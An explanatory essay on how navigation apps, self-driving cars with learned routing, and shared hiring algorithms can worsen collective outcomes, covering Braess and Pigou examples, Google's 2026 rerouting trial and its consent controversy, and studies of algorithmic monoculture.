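Navigation apps give drivers live traffic information for free. In 2013 Google, which already ran Google Maps, bought Waze, an app that collects traffic data from its users' phones. According to *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022), such apps combine the speeds and positions of all the phones they monitor to estimate congestion on each road, then suggest a new route to any user who could save time by switching. They look for the quickest route for that user, without accounting for the delay it causes others. In theory, this can make every user's trip longer, but it is harder to establish whether it has done so in real cities.

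### Shortcuts through small towns

In 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers off congested highways and through the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. In October 2024, travelers in an Italian mountain area followed Google Maps around a highway queue and got stuck in traffic jams in local villages. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues) describes both cases. Leonia responded in January 2018 by banning nonresidents from about 60 of its streets at rush hour. In Fremont, California, city transportation engineer Noe Veloso told local radio station KALW (2017) that Google Maps was still directing people to a route the city had restricted with signs. Fremont joined a program in which cities tell Waze about closed roads and new signs and get anonymous traffic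 data in return.

These observations are good evidence of local harm but little evidence about total travel time. Suppose apps send 400 of 4,000 highway drivers through a town, which saves all 4,000 drivers 2 minutes each but delays some residents by 8 minutes each. Total travel time falls by 4,000 minutes if 500 residents are delayed and rises by 4,000 minutes if 1,500 are, but residents would have the same complaint in both cases.

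These cases also don't show a Braess-type paradox, which would require the app users themselves to end up worse off. In Leonia, the drivers probably kept coming because the detour saved them time. In the Italian villages, the drivers who followed the app did get stuck, but they may have been better off than in the highway queue. If they were worse off, the app may have sent too many cars the same way before it detected the new jam. That would be overshooting, as with the fast learners on two identical roads, rather than a bad equilibrium.

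National statistics are no clearer. According to City Monitor, traffic on British motorways and main roads grew by about 10 percent between 2009 and 2019, while traffic on minor roads grew by more than a quarter. Apps may have contributed to the faster growth on minor roads, but so may the rise in home deliveries.

### Models of drivers with and without apps

Before smartphones, most drivers stuck to freeways and main roads because they knew few other routes. The journalist Alexis Madrigal argues that this ignorance limited the harm from selfish driving, and that apps now allow "a more perfect selfishness" (summarized in Planetizen, 2018).

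In 2016 Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen tested this idea in a model of the Los Angeles road network. Drivers without an app knew little about small roads, while drivers with one always found the quickest route. As more drivers got the app, average travel time and total distance fell, but traffic grew in the towns beside the highways. Théophile Cabannes, Bayen and colleagues later calculated how much time the average driver could save by switching to the quickest route. This saving is zero at equilibrium, and in their model it fell nearly to zero as app use spread. Apps may therefore bring real traffic closer to the equilibrium that theorists study, whether that equilibrium is good or bad.

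Other models are less favorable. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) reports that most studies of this kind model a single corridor or a small network and show congestion increasing with app use. City Monitor describes simulations by Bayen's team in which drivers who take shortcuts clog the minor roads while the main roads stay full. This could happen if cars leaving a highway wait at a traffic light and the queue backs up onto the highway. The Los Angeles model leaves out such effects because the travel time on each road depends only on that road's traffic.

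Storch, Schröder and Timme (2020), in *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support*, model how commuters' expectations change from day to day. Commuters without an app expect a route to take as long as it did the last time they used it. App users also give a weight κ, between 0 and 1, to the app's latest figure. For a route they did not take that day, their new estimate is

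(1 − κ) × old estimate + κ × app's figure.

Suppose a bypass took 40 minutes on a commuter's last trip there and the app now shows 20. With κ = 0.8, an app user expects 24 minutes, while a commuter without the app still expects 40. All commuters then choose a route at random, with higher probabilities for those they expect to be quicker.

App users share their travel times with one another but not with nonusers, and the two groups can end up on different routes. Storch and colleagues conclude from a model that this may waste road capacity and lengthen trips overall, but the model doesn't show how often this happens.

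### Real recommendations in simulated cities

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) used GPS records from private cars to estimate morning-peak trips in Florence, Milan and Rome. They then requested routes for these trips from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom and ran the traffic in a simulator that models individual vehicles, intersections and traffic lights.

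For each service, they raised the share of vehicles that followed its advice from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They chose those vehicles at random and ran each case ten times. They routed the remaining vehicles as if the drivers had imperfect knowledge, multiplying the expected time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5 and choosing the route that then looked fastest.

The researchers measured route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used. It rose by at most about 1 percent while adoption was low, then fell. At full adoption, it was 12 to 14 percent lower than with no adoption in Florence, 4 to 7 percent lower in Milan and 10 to 14 percent lower in Rome. Services tend to suggest the same route to everyone making the same trip. Routes from different services overlapped by 76 percent on average, so letting drivers use a mixture of services made little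 difference.

In light traffic, following the apps usually reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, the effect depended on the city. Florence had its lowest emissions at 70 to 80 percent adoption, about 27 percent below the level without apps. In Milan, emissions kept falling all the way to full adoption for Google Maps and TomTom, by 19 to 22 percent. Rome was different:

| Service in Rome, heavy traffic | Adoption with the lowest emissions | Increase at high adoption, compared with no adoption |
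|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 20% | 9.1% |
| Mapbox | 40% | 4.6% |
| Google Maps | 40% | 2.2% |
| TomTom, fastest route | 40% | 0.5% |
| TomTom, shortest route | 60% | none |
| TomTom, eco-routing | 70% | none |

The first four services follow the same pattern as the app in the Braess network with 4,000 drivers, where the average improved with a few users but worsened with many. This is probably because the services sent more traffic onto a few major roads that were already busy in Rome, while in Florence and Milan they made more use of roads that had room.

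Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that for most services the environmental benefits vanish at 60 to 80 percent adoption. But in Florence and Milan, emissions at full adoption are still lower than without apps, so at most the benefit of further adoption vanishes. The study measures emissions instead of travel time. The two are related, because cars burn more fuel in stop-and-go traffic, but a shorter route can cut emissions without saving time.

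The researchers repeated the test on an artificial grid of identical streets. When all vehicles made the same trip, emissions kept falling as more of them took the fastest route. When two streams of traffic crossed in the middle, emissions fell at first and then leveled off. Concentrating vehicles on the fastest route therefore seems to do harm mainly where streams of traffic get in each other's way.

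In these simulations, apps move traffic from small roads to main roads, the opposite of what happened in Leonia. This may be because the researchers requested routes for typical traffic, so no app was reacting to a sudden jam. It may also be because drivers without apps in these simulations make random mistakes that scatter them over small roads, whereas those in the Los Angeles model mostly keep to large ones. The estimated effect of an app therefore depends heavily on what people would do without it.

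The recommendations also don't change when the simulated roads fill up. Cornacchia and colleagues think feedback between apps and traffic would make the concentration worse, so their results probably understate it. But live data could also spread drivers out by steering them away from roads that have become slow. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) suggests another remedy, adjusting speed limits on the roads that attract the most traffic. In its simulations, this spreads drivers over more routes while preserving travel efficiency.

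### Google's ten-city trial

The best field evidence comes from an experiment that Google ran in ten US cities, including New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) is Google's summary of the results, which appeared in the journal *Nature Cities* in June 2026. In each city, the researchers picked about 100 regularly congested road segments and changed the Google Maps algorithm to penalize them. The app then preferred another route if it took about as long and used similar kinds of road.

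For six months, the researchers alternated between days with the changed algorithm and days with the ordinary one. They switched whole cities because rerouting one driver also speeds up other drivers' trips. If they had rerouted a random half of the drivers and compared them with the rest, both halves would have driven on the faster roads, and the comparison would not have shown the benefit.

Fewer than 2 percent of the observed trips got a different recommendation. On the targeted segments, speeds rose by about 2 percent and fuel consumption fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. Across all the segments that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, and by 0.5 percent at the busiest times. A gain of 0.35 percent saves about 6 seconds on a 30-minute trip.

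An SFGate report, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), adds that travel times fell by 0.7 percent. This matters because a long enough detour cancels the time saved by driving faster. In cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways, speeds on the targeted roads rose by about 4.6 percent.

Pigou's roads show how rerouting so few drivers can help. If an app sends 20 of the 1,000 drivers on the narrow road down the wide one, those 20 still need 60 seconds, but the other 980 now need only 58.8. Total travel time falls by almost 2 percent, and nobody's trip gets longer. Moving a driver to an equally quick road lowers the total whenever an extra car delays others less on that road than on the one the driver left. Cook and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the trial, similarly found that small reductions in traffic from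 New York's toll led to large gains in speed.

The trial is therefore good evidence that ordinary routing wastes some time. The gain was small, but the trial changed few trips. Simulations by Çolak and colleagues suggest that a central system could save significant time by giving moderate weight to the delay each trip causes other drivers.

However, the trial does not show that apps have made traffic worse. Drivers used Google Maps on every day of the experiment, so the researchers compared two versions of the app rather than traffic with and without it. Even without an app, drivers who know the roads well and choose selfishly would waste time. As in the discussion of Pigou's roads, the trial supports the claim that selfish routing is worse than the optimum, but not the claim that an upgrade made traffic worse.

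A permanent change might also help less than the trial did. The trial alternated the algorithm from day to day, so people had little chance to notice that a highway had become faster and start using it. Bayen, who also co-wrote the paper on the trial, told SFGate that if such rerouting is too successful, "more people will start driving" until the benefit is gone.

### Google's role and the dispute over consent

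Google owns the app, changed its algorithm and has a commercial interest in the result. Some of the people who worked on the study are at universities, and Michael Manville, a UCLA urban planning professor who was not involved, called it "a pretty nice empirical illustration of a longstanding idea." But independent researchers cannot repeat the experiment without Google's cooperation.

Arora and Kreidieh write that the gains benefit all road users, but the results they describe are averages over roads, which could hide losses for some drivers and residents. In Atlanta, the changed algorithm moved traffic from a central highway to many roads around the edge of the area. Traffic on each of these roads increased only slightly, but the people who live beside them may not welcome even that. The environmental benefit is also modest. Google's summary mentions potential savings of thousands of tons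 of carbon dioxide per city per year, while SFGate puts the savings at about 1,000 tons a year, the emissions of about 200 vehicles.

The trial became controversial that summer. Smith (2026) criticized it on the conservative site RedState under the headline *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers or the cities.

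In Google's defense, the alternative routes took about as long as the usual ones. Roepel (2026) points out in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route* that users can still select any route the app shows. Companies also constantly adjust their algorithms without asking anyone. But people use a navigation app because they expect it to serve them, and most cannot check whether a suggested route is the best one for them. Cornacchia and colleagues, writing about such experiments in general, say that large ones would require drivers' explicit consent.

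Telling drivers about the trial would probably have done it little harm. On Pigou's roads, the 20 rerouted drivers could each save only about a second by switching back. Drivers would have to give up more in a larger program, and if they stopped trusting it, they could switch to an app that always offers the quickest route. Bayen told SFGate that the study might not be a one-off and that city officials could use its findings on a larger scale. A city would then have to decide which streets should take the extra traffic, as Google did by itself in the trial.

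### Evidence that better information helps

Google's own researchers estimated in a 2021 study of Salt Lake City that Google Maps reduced travel time by an average of 6.5 percent and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 percent. Cornacchia and colleagues first described the study as evidence of real-world effects but now call it a simulation. Its estimates therefore depend, as their results do, on assumptions about what drivers would do without the app.

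Field evidence also suggests that people miss good routes when they have to find them on their own. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems studied commuters after a strike closed part of the London Underground in February 2014. About one in 20 of the affected commuters kept using a new route after the strike ended, presumably because it was better than their old one. An app could have shown them that route before the strike.

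The benefits of information are easier to see in public transport. Candace Brakewood, Gregory Macfarlane and Kari Watkins found in 2015 that weekday ridership on New York bus routes rose by about 2 percent after passengers could look up when the next bus would arrive. *Navigating Change*, a working paper from the economics network CESifo, examines real-time information and ridership for Google Maps. Attracting people to a bus is less likely to backfire than attracting them to a shortcut, because an extra passenger delays the others only slightly. If ridership grows enough, the operator may also run more buses, shortening everyone's wait.

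### The missing comparison

Nobody has measured total travel time in the same city with and without navigation apps, or at different levels of app use, while counting nonusers and residents as well as users. Google could come close by adapting the design of its trial. It could turn off live rerouting across a city on some days, or stop recommending small streets, and record how long everyone's trips take. Google hid its public display of live traffic in Ukraine in 2022, but drivers could still get directions that took traffic into account, and the war had changed where people drove.

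Even that experiment would not recreate the traffic of 2012. Drivers who have relied on an app for years may not know the routes they would have learned without one, so their first days without it would probably go worse than an ordinary day before apps existed. To find out whether apps made traffic better or worse, the researchers would have to keep the apps off until drivers had relearned the roads.

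## 2017 to 2026: self-driving vehicles that choose their own routes

A self-driving car takes whatever route its software picks, whereas a driver can ignore a navigation app. Self-driving cars could improve traffic by following one another more closely, which lets a road carry more of them, and by learning through trial and error which routes are quickest. But closer following can make the equilibrium worse, and cars that learn their routes may never reach the equilibrium.

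### How shorter gaps raise capacity

A moving car takes up its length plus the gap in front of it. Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2018), in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, calculate this space as L + vτ, where L is the car's length, v its speed and τ the reaction time of its driver or software. Suppose cars are 5 meters long, human drivers need 1.5 seconds to react and software needs 0.5. At 30 meters per second on a highway, a human-driven car takes up 50 meters and a self-driving car 20. A lane can then carry 2,160 human-driven cars an hour or 5,400 self-driving ones, 2.5 times as many. At 10 meters per second on a street, a human-driven car takes up 20 meters and a self-driving car 10, so capacity only doubles.

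Let m be a road's capacity when all cars are human-driven and M its capacity when all are self-driving. If h human-driven and s self-driving cars use the road each hour, together they take up h/m + s/M of its capacity. Putting this into a standard delay formula gives

travel time = a + γ·(h/m + s/M)^β,

where a is the time on an empty road, and γ and β describe how steeply delay rises with traffic.

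This formula assumes that a self-driving car can follow any car closely. If it can do so only behind another self-driving car, capacity rises more slowly at first. When 30 percent of the cars on the highway are self-driving, in random order, only 9 percent of all cars are self-driving cars behind another self-driving car, and capacity rises by about 6 percent instead of 22. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), which models lane choice at highway ramps, also warns against expecting a smooth transition to automated traffic.

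### When every road gains equally

Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State of Traffic Networks?*, asked whether these capacity gains always shorten trips when every car still takes its own quickest route. The gains do not lengthen trips if all cars share a starting point and destination and every road's capacity grows by the same proportion.

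The proof treats a self-driving car as a fraction of a human-driven one. If each self-driving car takes up 40 percent as much space as a human-driven car on every road, automating half of 4,000 cars has the same effect on travel times as removing 1,200 of them. With a single starting point and destination, less traffic never lengthens the equilibrium trip. Even on the Braess network with the shortcut open, this automation would cut the trip from 80 minutes to 56.

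With several starting points or destinations, total delay can rise even if every road gains equally. An example from Mehr and Horowitz can be restated with three towns, A, B and C. Each road takes 1 minute per thousand human-driven cars, and the direct road from A to C takes an extra 90 minutes. Drivers from A to C can also go through B. A self-driving car takes up a quarter of the usual space. If all the cars going from A to B become self-driving, the trips change as follows:

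| Trip | Cars | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17,000 | 18 | 9.5 |
| A to C | 20,000 | 109 | 104.75 |
| B to C | 90,000 | 91 | 95.25 |
| Average | 127,000 | 84.1 | 85.3 |

The freed space on the road from A to B attracts drivers bound for C. The number of them going through B rises from 1,000 to 5,250, and they slow down the 90,000 cars already on the road from B to C. The upgraded cars gain, so this is more a case of harm to others than a Braess-type paradox. Mehr and Horowitz suggest this could happen if a rich neighborhood automates first.

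They also prove limits on such harm when every road gains equally from automation. Automation can raise total delay by at most a third if delay on each road increases linearly with traffic, and to at most 2.15 times its original level if delay increases with the fourth power of traffic. They don't know whether any network reaches these limits.

### When some roads gain more than others

Automation can make everyone's trip slower, including for the self-driving cars, if it increases capacity more on some roads than on others. Mehr and Horowitz show this on Braess's 1968 network with 6 units of traffic. In their example, self-driving cars take up less space only on the connecting road, so automation has the same effect as widening that shortcut. Cars on the shortcut would save time if nobody changed routes, but more cars switch to it and crowd the two narrow roads at either end.

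Total delay is 504.3 without automation. When a tenth of the cars are self-driving, it rises to 518.6 in the worst equilibrium, where all the self-driving cars use the shortcut. All routes take equally long, so there is also an equilibrium in which these cars avoid the shortcut and the total stays at 504.3. When every car is self-driving, the total is 552 in every equilibrium, because the network is then exactly Braess's original one, where every trip takes 92 units of time.

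The size of the harm depends on an implausible number. Mehr and Horowitz print the connecting road's original capacity as 0.5, which automation doubles to 1. But their totals follow only if the original capacity is 0.02, so that automation multiplies it by 50. The two versions compare as follows:

| Share of cars automated | Total delay if capacity rises 50-fold | Total delay if capacity doubles |
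|---|---|---|
| None | 504.3 | 544.8 |
| A tenth (worst equilibrium) | 518.6 | 547.0 |
| All | 552 | 552 |

Full automation raises total delay by 9.5 percent in one case and 1.3 percent in the other. In a further example, the capacity of the other four roads also rises by about a tenth. Total delay under full automation is then 542.5, still worse than the first case's baseline of 504.3 but slightly better than the second's 544.8. Estimates of the real capacity gain go up to about threefold, so the paradox is possible with realistic gains, but on this network it is small and easily reversed.

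### A better optimum that nobody reaches

Self-driving cars can also raise the price of anarchy without making anyone's trip longer. On Pigou's roads with 10,000 human-driven cars, every trip takes 1 minute, and a planner could cut the total only from 10,000 minutes to 9,750. If 9,000 of the cars become self-driving and follow one another so closely that they add no delay on the narrow road, human drivers still crowd onto that road until it takes a minute, so the total stays at 10,000. But a planner could now cut the total to 1,000 minutes by sending the 1,000 human-driven cars down the wide road and letting the self-driving ones cross the narrow road in zero minutes.

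The price of anarchy rose from 1.03 to 10 because the optimum improved, and more self-driving cars would raise it further. Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2017), in *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, used a similar example to prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit with two types of vehicle, even when delays are straight-line functions of traffic.

There is again a limit if neither type takes up more than k times as much space as the other on any road. In 2017 Lazar and colleagues proved a limit of 4/(4 − k) for straight-line delays, which holds only for k below 4. Their 2018 article adds a limit of 4k/3 for any k. When human-driven cars take up 2.5 times as much space, the lower of the two limits is 2.67, twice the usual 4/3. With fourth-power delays the corresponding limit is 84, too high to be of much use.

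Part of the increase comes from cars sorting themselves onto the wrong roads. Lazar and colleagues point out that self-driving cars may leave shorter gaps than human drivers do on highways but longer ones on neighborhood streets, to protect pedestrians. Suppose self-driving cars take up 2.5 times as much space as human-driven cars on one road, and the reverse is true on another. If each type uses the road where it takes up more space, trips can take 2.5 times as long as they would if the two groups swapped roads, yet no single car would save time by switching.

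### Separate tolls for people and software

A toll can sort the two types of car between roads, but usually only if they pay different amounts. To keep human drivers off Pigou's narrow road, the toll must be worth at least a minute of travel time, and self-driving cars paying the same toll would gain nothing by using the road either. If the toll for self-driving cars is lower by the value of one second, they all take the narrow road, and the total falls to 1,000 minutes. *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2021) proves that on parallel roads an arbitrarily small difference in tolls is enough. *Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019) shows that with equal tolls, total delay can exceed the optimum by any factor.

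In less extreme cases, equal tolls may do nearly as well as separate ones. In an example from *Pricing Traffic Networks with Mixed Vehicle Autonomy* (Mehr and Horowitz, 2019), the best equal tolls lead to a total delay of 195.6, compared with an optimum of 193.5. The best separate tolls charge each car for the delay it causes, so a self-driving car that takes up 40 percent as much road space as a human-driven car pays 40 percent as much. Mehr and Horowitz prove that if this percentage is the same on every road, every equilibrium under these tolls is optimal. If it varies between roads, at least one equilibrium is optimal, but traffic may settle at a worse one.

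Separate tolls would be harder to defend politically. *The Role of Differentiation* notes that human drivers would probably pay more, although the owners of self-driving cars may be richer.

### Ten cars that learn at once

All these results assume that cars reach an equilibrium. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether self-driving cars would find one by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. The self-driving cars differ from human-driven ones only in how they choose routes.

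In the simulation, 22 cars make the same trip every day. The short road has a yield sign where it meets the long road. If everyone takes the short road, the average trip takes 53.1 seconds, and if everyone takes the long one, it takes 65.9. Both outcomes are equilibria. No car gains by leaving the long road alone, because it would have to wait for all the others at the junction.

The researchers started with everyone on the short road and replaced one human driver with a learning car. Every method they tried soon found that the short road was best. They then replaced ten drivers and let the cars learn for about 8,000 simulated days, or 22 years. These are some of the average trips afterward, in seconds:

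| Learning method | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before automation) | – | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| MAPPO | 57.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| IPPO | 59.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| QMIX | 67.9 | 66.2 | 67.0 |
| IQL | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| ISAC | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.8 |

MAPPO and IPPO, two versions of a widely used method, eventually sent nearly all the cars down the short road. With the other five methods tested, the cars chose almost at random, and the average trip took longer than in the worse of the two equilibria. For some methods, these problems appeared with only four learners.

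This is a failure to learn rather than a worse equilibrium. If everyone took the short road, the trip would still take 53.1 seconds, and no car would gain by switching. But while the cars experiment, each one's travel time depends on which roads the others try that day, which makes it hard to learn which road is better.

Human drivers who react to the disruption can make it last. When Psarou and colleagues let the human drivers switch roads too, even MAPPO and IPPO failed to restore the good outcome. Traffic shifted toward the long road, and trips averaged 72.3 seconds with MAPPO and 70.1 seconds with IPPO. The learning period had pushed drivers toward a worse equilibrium that had existed all along.

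A carmaker could avoid most of the random experimenting that does the damage here by having its cars start with the routes people already take and change them cautiously. It could also train the cars in a simulator first, so that no real driver suffers from their experiments, though Psarou and colleagues say that no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough.

### Selfish, social and malicious cars

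Learning went better in a larger simulation by some of the same researchers. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2024), 1,200 drivers cross the small Hungarian town of Csömör, each with a choice of three routes. After 1,000 days, 377 of them switch to self-driving cars. These cars learn for 3,000 days while the human drivers keep to their habits, and then both groups adapt for another 2,000. The researchers tried six rules for rewarding the cars, with these changes in travel time:

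| What each car tries to do | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip (selfish) | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten its own trip and lengthen human drivers' (competitive) | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and those of self-driving cars (collaborative) | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and everyone's (social) | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
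| Shorten everyone's trip (altruistic) | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Lengthen human drivers' trips (malicious) | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

Selfish cars slightly improved the overall average but made human drivers slightly worse off. Part of the cars' advantage may come from how the researchers modeled people. The simulated human drivers choose routes partly at random, while the cars have data on which routes earlier vehicles took.

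The altruistic cars increased total travel time, although their only goal was to reduce it. In theory, altruists can get stuck in bad arrangements, but these cars probably just failed to learn. Each car was rewarded for lowering the average travel time of everyone who set out within five minutes of it, and one car's choice of route barely changes that average.

A more precise reward avoids this problem. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) rerun each simulated day without a given car to measure how much it delayed the others, then subtract a penalty for that delay from the car's reward, much like a marginal-cost toll. In one case, a car on the long road delayed another at the yield sign by 21 seconds.

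On the network with 22 cars, this reward brought the learners close to the best outcome in as little as 100 days. In the runs without random variation in traffic, the averages in seconds were:

| Reward | Self-driving cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | 62.0 to 65.7 | 64.4 to 70.3 |
| With a penalty for delaying others | 56.8 to 59.2 | 50.9 to 51.9 |

Each range covers three learning methods, and the second row combines two versions of the penalty, one for delaying other self-driving cars and one for delaying anyone. The improvement is large partly because the short road is best for each car and for the group, so the penalty only makes the right choice easier to recognize.

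In a simulation of the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where the two goals conflict, the penalty made almost no difference. With 10 self-driving cars among 111, all the cars' travel times totaled 27,494 seconds under the selfish reward. A penalty for delaying anyone cut this by 5 seconds, while a penalty for delaying only other self-driving cars raised it by 1. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The method would also take a lot of computation in a city, because each car's penalty requires another run of the simulation.

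### A simple rule that beats the learners

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 29 real road networks for comparing such methods. In its main test, 40 percent of drivers in three towns switch to self-driving cars, which learn for 6,000 days. The researchers compared four learning methods with a rule that needs no learning, which is to take the route that would be quickest if the roads were empty. The average trips, in minutes, were:

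| Town | All drivers before automation | Self-driving cars, best learning method | Self-driving cars, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Arnoult | 3.15 | 3.12 | 3.01 |
| Provins | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.76 |
| Ingolstadt | 4.21 | 4.55 | 4.37 |

The simple rule performed best in all three towns. Only QMIX, and only in Saint-Arnoult, brought the self-driving cars' average travel time below its level before automation, in two of three runs. More training did not help, and the simple rule still did better when the researchers automated every car in Saint-Arnoult. The learners could have chosen the same routes as the rule, so these results are further evidence that they failed to learn.

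The effect on human drivers is less clear. With QMIX in Saint-Arnoult, their trips averaged 3.25 minutes, compared with 3.15 for all drivers before automation. Akman and colleagues conclude that automation harmed them. But human drivers needed about 3.25 minutes whichever method the self-driving cars used, even when those cars chose routes at random. The people who kept driving may have had longer trips even before automation.

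### Simulators and streets

None of these studies measured traffic around robotaxis in service. The results on road capacity come from equations that assume equilibrium, and those on learning come from simulators. *URB* deliberately gives self-driving cars the same driving style as human drivers, so it leaves out any gain from shorter gaps between cars. It also assumes that all the self-driving cars belong to one fleet and that each traveler repeats the same trip at the same time every day.

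Measuring the gaps that robotaxis keep on highways and small streets would show whether capacity rises at all, and whether some roads gain much more than others. To judge the risk from learning, researchers would also need to know how robotaxi companies choose routes. A company that plans its cars' routes centrally, from live traffic data, would not have ten cars disrupting one another's learning at a yield sign, but its routes could still delay everyone else.

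## 2021 to 2026: more accurate predictors in competition

Cars harm one another by taking up space on the same road, but firms can harm one another without sharing a road or queue if a more accurate tool leads them all to make the same mistakes. Researchers call such reliance on one predictor algorithmic monoculture, after the planting of a single crop that one disease can wipe out. The hedge funds that followed similar strategies in 2007 were harmed by that similarity only when something forced a sale. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can also make decisions worse in ordinary times.

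### Two employers and one algorithm

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgment or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the errors in the firms' own judgments are independent. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

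Suppose there are thousands of candidates. One is exceptional and worth 100 to whichever firm hires them, and the rest are worth nothing extra. A firm's own judgment ranks the exceptional candidate first half the time, and the algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. Otherwise the candidate lands at a random place in the list, almost certainly too far down for either firm to reach. The average values of the people they hire are as follows, Firm 1's first:

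| | Firm 2 uses its own judgment | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses its own judgment | 37.5, 37.5 | 32.5, 52.5 |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm | 52.5, 32.5 | 35, 35 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it, and each firm's average falls from 37.5 to 35. When the firms judge independently, both miss the exceptional candidate only 25 percent of the time. When both use the algorithm, they make the same mistakes and miss the candidate 30 percent of the time. This is a Braess-type paradox because the firms themselves end up worse off.

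A better algorithm can also do more harm than a worse one:

| How often the algorithm finds the candidate | Firms that use it | How often a firm hires the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0 | 75% |
| 60% | 1 | 80% |
| 70% | 2 | 70% |
| 80% | 2 | 80% |

When the algorithm is 60 percent accurate, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own judgment, so only one firm uses the algorithm. (There is also an equilibrium in which each firm chooses between the two at random, and they find the candidate 72 percent of the time.) At 70 percent, the algorithm is accurate enough that both firms use it, but the extra accuracy doesn't make up for losing the second opinion.

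Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under two conditions, some algorithm causes this loss no matter how accurate the firms' own judgment is. One condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. A firm that hires second therefore does better with an independent ranking than with its rival's. The other condition is that a firm hiring second gets a better candidate, on average, if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

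The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' own judgment. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own judgment. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two, which in the example happens when the algorithm finds the candidate two-thirds of the time. Both options are then worth the same to the firm, but by the second condition, its own judgment would be worth more if the rival also used its own. So both firms are worse off when they both use the algorithm than when neither does. A tiny further improvement makes them strictly prefer the algorithm but still leaves them worse off than without it.

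The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates whose scores contain normally distributed errors. But in the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place in the ranking by a random draw weighted toward better candidates, the second choice on a shared list is as good as the first choice on a fresh one, so sharing does no harm. With some other kinds of error, a firm can do better by copying its rival's ranking.

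When the loss occurs, it may be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples with three candidates, it is about 4 percent. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

### A limit of one half

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked how large the loss can get. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg who co-wrote the 2021 article.) They allow any number of firms, each with its own choice of shared and private rankings, and prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2. In the example above, the firms would do best if one used the algorithm and the other its own judgment. The two firms would then hire the exceptional candidate 85 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, a ratio of 1.21.

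To prove the limit, fix the order in which the firms hire and look at the person each firm would hire at the social optimum. Call that person "snatched" if a firm earlier in the order hires them at equilibrium, and "available" otherwise. There are two cases:

- The snatched people account for at least half the optimal value. Since firms hire all of them at equilibrium too, the equilibrium is worth at least half the optimum.
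- The available people account for more than half. Each firm could switch to the ranking it uses at the optimum. Whenever its optimal hire is available, it would get that person or someone higher on the list. So the firms' gains from switching one at a time would add up to at least half the optimal value, and since no firm can do better by switching at equilibrium, they must already be getting that much.

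The argument fits Roughgarden's smoothness method, so the limit also covers firms that learn with vanishing regret.

The second case assumes that someone higher on the list is, on average, at least as good as someone lower. Kleinberg and colleagues guarantee this with a condition they call stochastic consistency. For any two candidates and any two places on the list, with everyone else's place fixed, the better candidate must be at least as likely as the worse one to get the higher place. Mallows rankings meet this condition, as do scores with independent errors from many common distributions, including the normal.

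Without the condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. One of their examples, reduced to three firms, has six candidates worth 6, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. A shared algorithm ranks the candidate worth 3 first, followed by the two worth 0. Firms using their own judgment put the candidates worth 1, 2 and 6 at the top, in that order. If all three firms use their own judgment, they hire people worth 9 in total. But if those three candidates are worth very slightly less than 1, 2 and 6, each firm prefers the algorithm whatever the others do, so all three use it and hire people worth 3 in total.

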